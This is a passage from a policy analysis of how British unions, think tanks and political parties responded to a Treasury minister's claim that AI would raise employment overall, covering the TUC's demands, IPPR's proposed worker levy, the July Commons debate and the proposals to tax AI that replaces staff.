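Jones also said, without giving examples, that some businesses were considering laying off staff with 10 to 15 years' experience and keeping younger, cheaper people who were better at using AI. If he is right, policies aimed mostly at people under 25 will miss much of the problem. He agreed with Tomlinson that the new economy would create jobs, "as it always does". But he said that "the transition matters", and warned that leaving it to the market risked the kind of lasting damage that deindustrialisation had done.

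On the same day, Kendall (2026) wrote in *Prepare or decline* that some jobs would decline as AI spread and that others would "disappear altogether". She complained that the government had not yet made AI a top priority and that no dedicated department was left to lead the work. She wanted every department to have its own AI minister.

None of the ministers quoted here repeated or withdrew Tomlinson's claim about jobs "overall" after March. Repeating it would have committed them to a forecast that the government's own researchers could not yet make, and voters would have taken a withdrawal to mean that the Treasury now expected AI to reduce employment.

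## How unions, parties and commentators responded

Few people replied to Tomlinson. The Morning Star, a left-wing daily, reported the same day that he had denied AI would cause "a jobs massacre" and objected that he had not said where the new jobs would be. No union, opposition party or think tank appears to have answered him by name, possibly because he was speaking in a television interview hours before a major lecture, which gave them something bigger to respond to.

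Most of the published reaction either responds to Reeves's lecture or comes from people who already had settled views on AI and work. Much of it is compatible with what Tomlinson said. The TUC and the Conservative front bench both accept that new technology tends to create jobs as well as remove them. They disagree with the government about how good the jobs will be, who will profit, and whether ministers are making it too expensive to employ people.

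### Replies to the lecture

Mel Stride, the shadow chancellor, appears in the same Press Association report as Tomlinson, but his comment was not a Conservative response on jobs. In the version that Nation.Cymru published, Stride said Reeves "would rather point the finger at Brexit" than accept that Labour's choices had damaged the economy. His party also accused her of wanting to undo Brexit, which the government denied.

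Employers were more supportive. John Foster of the CBI (2026), which represents British businesses, included support for AI adoption among the measures that would help with the country's weak productivity. He backed the policy Tomlinson had defended, but his reason was that it might help growth.

The Spectator's *Does Rachel Reeves know anything about AI?* (2026) asked why AI needed public money when private investors were already putting so much into it, and suggested that lower taxes and lighter employment law might do more good. This is mainly an argument about how to help the AI industry, but cheaper hiring would also affect the number of jobs, and small firms say labour costs make them reluctant to recruit. The government's case for the money is about control of the technology. James Frith, a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in July that £500 million would let the state back promising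 British firms, according to Hansard (2026). He also said Britain already attracted the third-highest private investment in AI, which gives some support to the magazine's doubts about the need for public money.

The Spectator also asked, mockingly, why the state had taken on another 5,410 administrative staff in the year to September, a rise of 1%, if AI was so useful. The increase is mild evidence for Tomlinson's view, since the government was one of the country's keenest advocates of AI and was still recruiting the sort of people AI is supposed to replace. It may equally mean that government departments had barely started using AI.

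Giles Wilkes reviewed the lecture for the Institute for Government, a think tank, in *The Good, the Bad and the Unrealistic in Rachel Reeves's second Mais lecture*. He welcomed Reeves's ambition on AI because politicians usually talk more about its risks than its potential. He was less impressed by Labour's habit of creating new bodies (the lecture's main new measure on jobs was an institute), and pointed out that setting up an institute or a fund for something does not make it happen.

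Wilkes mainly complained that Reeves avoided trade-offs by promising both a more dynamic economy and more security for everyone. He thought the recent unemployment figures showed that a government cannot have higher pay, stronger job security, more public investment and rising employment at the same time. This criticism concerns the number of jobs, but he blamed policy for the problem, not AI. He also thought it unrealistic to promise that people would share in the prosperity AI creates, and invited readers to imagine a Labour politician of the early 2000s saying that about the internet. He argued that ministers will slow innovation if they try to protect people from every disruption.

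Wilkes was a little unfair to Reeves when he wrote that she had tried to reassure her audience that nobody would lose out. She had warned of "bumps in the road", and people can share in the gains even if others lose. But his underlying point is a good one, and it applies to Tomlinson too. A government that expects some people to lose their livelihoods, and thinks the change is worth it, could say so instead of using the word "overall", which allows for those losses without stating them.

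Writing for the Resolution Foundation, where Tomlinson used to work, Hale (2026) argued in *Growth Mais-day* that the ambition to have the fastest AI adoption in the G7 was neither clear nor realistic, given Britain's starting point compared with the United States. If Hale is right, British firms may not get a head start on foreign rivals, and that head start is one of the better reasons to expect faster adoption to create jobs in Britain. Hale welcomed the plan to monitor AI's effects on work but said policy would have to respond if unemployment rose as much as some people fear. The government can cite the AI Economics Institute in response.

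### Who decides and who gains

The TUC had already published a "worker first" strategy for AI in August 2025. In a poll the TUC released with the strategy, half of respondents were worried about how AI would affect their jobs, and a majority thought workers should have as much say as business in how employers use AI.

Nowak (2026) developed the argument in his Blyth speech, nearly six weeks before Tomlinson's interview. He said that some jobs would go, others would change and new ones would appear, "as with any wave of technological change", which is close to Tomlinson's reading of history. Nowak also mentioned a Morgan Stanley study that found Britain was already losing more jobs to AI than it was gaining. That finding would directly contradict Tomlinson, but Nowak gave no figures, and the national employment data are too imprecise to confirm or refute a modest loss.

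The TUC's position is closer still to Tomlinson's. In *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, its written evidence to a 2026 inquiry by the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, the TUC accepts that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed, agrees that AI may create new kinds of jobs, and considers a "rapid collapse" in employment unlikely. It wants to know whether and when the new jobs will appear, how good they will be, and who will be able to get them. A correct claim about total employment would not answer the last two questions.

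The TUC points out that employers can use the same technology either to help staff do better work or to manage with fewer of them. Managers usually make that choice without asking workers, who know which tasks the software handles badly. The TUC thinks this is largely why AI has not yet delivered the productivity gains its makers promised. Some of its evidence is out of date, such as a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when using AI tools from early 2025. Disappointing results would also be an odd reason to fear job losses, because a firm has little reason to cut staff if a tool saves no labour. The case for giving workers a say is stronger where AI does save labour.

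One of the TUC's best examples concerns lower pay rather than job losses. Researchers at Oxford University studied Uber after it began using an algorithm in 2023 to vary fares and drivers' pay. Passengers paid more per trip, but drivers' hourly income before costs fell by about a seventh, from over £22 to just over £19, while Uber's commission rose from roughly 25% to 29%. Drivers' pay could fall in this way even if their number stayed the same or grew.

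The TUC also quotes a result on pay from Klein Teeselink's British study. At firms highly exposed to AI, average pay rose by more than £1,300 while junior posts fell by 5.8%. Employing fewer juniors raises a firm's average pay, but not by that much. In a firm with 80 people on £45,000 and 20 juniors on £25,000, losing 5.8% of the juniors would add less than £200 to the average. The people who kept their jobs therefore probably did gain, while firms offered fewer openings to everyone else.

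The TUC wants workers to have more say in decisions about AI. It proposes extending the law on collective bargaining to cover the introduction of AI, so that employers would have to negotiate over it. It also wants workers to elect a third of the directors of any firm with more than 250 employees. The TUC would attach conditions to public money, for example by making the National Wealth Fund favour companies that create good jobs. TUC Cymru, which represents unions in Wales, wants public research spending to go towards AI that supports workers and does not deskill or replace them.

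The TUC wants the government to tax wealth and charge the same rates on capital gains as on income, to change who benefits from AI. Nowak calls the workers' share of the benefits a "digital dividend". He also suggested a universal learning allowance to support people financially while they study, whether they are out of work or want to change jobs. That would fill the largest gap in the government's measures. Healey met one of the TUC's smaller demands in September when he restored the Union Learning Fund.

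Of these ideas, the conditions on research money could do the most to increase the number of jobs. Autor and his colleagues found that new kinds of work tend to appear where inventors improve what workers produce, so inventors' goals matter. Bargaining is better at protecting people who already have jobs. The three applicants in Tomlinson's example do not work for the firm, so nobody would consult them. Staff offered higher pay in return for leaving vacancies unfilled might well accept.

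How the gains are divided can also affect the number of jobs. If the remaining staff take the whole saving as pay, the firm can't cut its prices to win new customers. Any replacement jobs then depend on what the staff buy. They would probably spend more of the money in Britain than an overseas shareholder would.

The government replied that it agrees with much of this. Kate Dearden, the minister responsible for employment rights, told MPs on 8 July that successful adoption "has to bring workers with us", according to the transcript of the hearing, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). That day she opened a consultation on the technology employers use to monitor and manage staff, with options ranging from guidance to regulation. The consultation concerns job quality and would not stop a firm from replacing staff. In May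 an MP had asked her whether employment protections would be adequate if AI replaced some roles. In her answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Conditions of Employment* (2026), she promised monitoring and training but no new rights.

Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, told Dearden he had not heard any member of the Cabinet boldly explain how higher productivity from AI would raise pay. He asked whether she believed there was such a story to tell. She replied, "We are absolutely creating one."

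### Other unions

Prospect, which represents engineers, scientists and other professionals, works most closely with ministers. Its general secretary, Mike Clancy, backed Starmer's AI plan in January 2025 but wanted staff to have a meaningful say (Dunton, 2025, *Civil servants 'must have voice' in AI rollout, union chief says*). Clancy has since joined the government's expert panel on AI and work, which also has a CBI member (Bectu, *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and Future of Work panel*). He also co-chairs the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, which deals with people who have yet to find a first job. When ministers announced the alliance in June, Kate Bell of the TUC called their measures "tentative first steps" and asked for legal rights over how employers introduce AI (Morning Star, *Labour's AI support package lacks 'concrete action,' unions say*).

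The GMB, a large general union, is more pessimistic. Its *CEC special report organising 2026* (2026) warns that more employers intend to use AI and robots to reduce their reliance on people. It argues that Labour's industrial and skills policies do too little for workers, which puts more "decent, unionised jobs" at risk. Those jobs could disappear even if total employment grew. Only 22% of British employees belong to a union. If an office closed and restaurants hired the same number of people, total employment would not change, but union membership would probably fall.

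Usdaw, the shopworkers' union, won unanimous support at the TUC's annual congress in September 2025 for a motion that AI should enhance work instead of replacing it (Usdaw, *TUC 2025*, 2025). Another congress motion, the TUC's *Motion 63 AI*, called for unions to press the government to collect figures on how many jobs AI has removed. Those figures would be useful, but they would not test the Treasury's claim about the total number of jobs.

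Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, does not seem to have replied to Tomlinson or the lecture. Its response to the Spring Statement two weeks earlier, in Labour Outlook's *Workers need immediate change that they can touch and feel* (2026), was about the cost of living and support for British industry.

### IPPR's levy and portable benefits

IPPR published its own plan for workers on 29 May, based partly on a survey. According to IPPR's *Overhaul worker rights to prevent AI-driven inequality* (2026), one in five workers said AI was making their job worse, half had no say in decisions about it, and one in 25 said they had already lost a job because of it. The last figure looks too high. One in 25 of the 34.6 million people in work would be about 1.4 million, or roughly three years of job losses from all causes at the Tony Blair Institute's average rate. Some of these people may be freelancers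 who lost a client, and others may blame AI for a job they would have lost anyway.

Like the TUC, IPPR wants employers to be legally required to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it. Its more original proposal, in *Strike while AI is hot*, is a system of benefits that workers would keep when they change jobs. A "worker support levy" would pay into a shared fund, and each worker would have a digital wallet to spend on training, legal help, or membership of a union or another accredited organisation. This would reach people whom workplace bargaining misses, such as freelancers and people who often change employers.

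IPPR's article does not set a rate for the levy. If the levy raised £100 a year for each of Britain's 30.2 million employees, the fund would receive about £3 billion. Shared equally, that would give each employee £100, which might buy a short course. If the money went only to half a million displaced people, they would get about £6,000 each, enough for a serious qualification. The main difficulty is that a wallet for everybody is easier to defend politically, but most of the money would go to people who are not about to lose their jobs.

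The levy could also work against its own purpose, because if employers paid it as a percentage of wages, employing people would become more expensive compared with using software. The plan would do more for job quality and how the gains are shared than for the number of jobs, though good training could shorten the time people spend out of work. Ministers have announced neither the levy nor the wallet.

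### What the opposition parties think

The parties said more about AI and jobs in July than they had in March. On 8 July the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan opened a debate on AI's effects on society, which Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* (2026) reproduces. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, made roughly the same argument as Tomlinson. He said earlier technologies had "ultimately led to more jobs through elasticity of demand", and gave the example of car manufacturing, where mass production made cars so cheap that the industry employed more people. The example is fair, but customers do not respond so strongly to lower prices in every industry.

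Spencer argued that Labour had made people too expensive to employ by raising employers' National Insurance and the minimum wage and by tightening employment law. Job losses in hospitality give this some support. He asked the government to summarise how its tax and employment policies had affected the AI sector. Frith did not provide a summary, but replied that there was "little conclusive evidence that AI is reducing employment". If that is right, Spencer's explanation for weak hiring is more plausible.

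Damian Hinds, a former Conservative education secretary, was less sure what would happen. He suspected that some firms were hiring fewer graduates because business was poor, but said they were investing in AI because it sounded better. He accepted that labour markets had adapted to earlier upheavals over time, but said of the delay, which Tomlinson had not mentioned, that "sometimes it is that gap that makes the difference".

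The Liberal Democrats raised the subject before Tomlinson did. When Hillier questioned the Treasury about young people's jobs on 10 March, she said their MP Freddie van Mierlo had just brought up AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). In July the party's spokeswoman, Victoria Collins, said companies were looking at how AI could cut costs, so it was a bad time to make employment more expensive. She wanted tax credits for training and a single national plan for skills, from primary school to the workplace. Frith responded on skills by listing the government's existing training schemes.

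No Green or Reform UK MP spoke in the debate, and neither party appears to have responded to Tomlinson's claim.

Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to cushion job losses from AI. The Spectator Australia found this hard to reconcile with the European Central Bank's evidence that firms adopting AI hire more people. Hinds objected instead that people who recommend a basic income as the answer to AI tended to want one years before they had heard of AI.

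### Taxing AI that replaces staff

Tomlinson and Duncan-Jordan had disagreed about tax more than four months before the interview. In October 2025 Duncan-Jordan asked the Treasury whether firms should pay the equivalent of employer National Insurance for each AI agent that does work people used to do. Tomlinson replied, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that employers pay National Insurance on what their employees earn. AI agents earn nothing, so it was "not clear on what basis" anyone would charge it. Duncan-Jordan told Vickers that this was "a bit dismissive". He was worried about the money the state would lose when firms stopped paying people, and had not meant that software was an employee.

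Tomlinson was right that the tax would be hard to charge. A firm could use one program to do the work of fifty clerks, or fifty programs to do the same work, so it could largely choose how many "agents" it had. But he did not address the revenue the state would lose, which depends on whether displaced people find other work.

Suppose a firm replaces a clerk on £30,000 with an AI system that costs £10,000 a year. At 2026-27 tax rates, the state collected about £8,600 a year from the clerk's job: £3,750 in employer National Insurance, £1,400 in employee contributions and £3,500 in income tax. Replacing the clerk raises the firm's profit by £23,750, on which it pays about £5,900 in corporation tax at the main rate. If the clerk stays out of work, the Treasury is about £2,700 a year worse off, before paying any benefits. If the clerk finds a new job at the same salary, the Treasury is £5,900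 better off. A minister therefore has a fairly good reason to want a new tax only if they doubt that displaced workers will find other jobs.

By July Duncan-Jordan had expanded his proposals. Those for helping workers closely follow Nowak's Blyth speech, down to the job subsidies for people "at the sharp end of industrial change". He also proposed a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI, and wanted to extend the digital services tax to AI companies. That tax is a 2% charge on the British revenue of large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces. He cited polling by the New Contract, a campaign group, in which about six in ten people expected the gains from AI to go to wealthy investors and big corporations, while 7% expected everyone to share them fairly.

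Another Labour MP, Anneliese Dodds, proposed international talks that could lead to a "token tax", which might start only once AI's effect on employment had passed a set threshold. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models process, and many suppliers charge by the token. Anna Gelderd, also a Labour MP, wanted a national fund to capture some of the wealth that companies make from public data, much as Norway had done with its oil.

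| What the state would tax | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI agent | Aims to replace lost National Insurance directly | Firms can change the number of agents without changing the work |
| Firms that replace many staff with AI | Targets displacement | Misses firms that stop hiring, and new firms that never had the staff |
| Tokens | Suppliers already count them | Falls on AI that helps staff as well as AI that replaces them |
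| AI companies' British revenue | Raises money from foreign owners | Companies may pass the cost on to British customers |
| Capital gains, at the same rates as pay | Avoids having to define AI | Also falls on investment that creates jobs |

The levy on replacing staff would not apply to Tomlinson's own example, because a firm that hires six or seven people instead of ten has replaced nobody. It would also favour new companies over established ones. In the debate, Collins described "donkeycorns", businesses worth a billion dollars with only one or two people. They would pay nothing, while an older competitor that cut 200 jobs to keep up would have to pay the levy.

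Spencer objected that the levy was protectionism, which would stop British firms adapting and send jobs abroad. The French research on automation supports him, but only for industries that compete with foreign firms. He and Duncan-Jordan agreed that government policy makes people expensive compared with machines, but Duncan-Jordan would raise the tax on machines, while Spencer would start by easing the taxes and rules on employing people.

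Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked Spencer how the government would fund public services if AI agents and robots did work that people now pay tax on. Spencer called this "a future hypothetical". The OBR had already estimated in March that a version of this scenario would lower tax receipts by £6 billion a year. Frith did not address the levy or any of the other proposed taxes in his reply to the debate. Tomlinson's two-sentence answer of November 2025 appears to be the government's most specific response so far.
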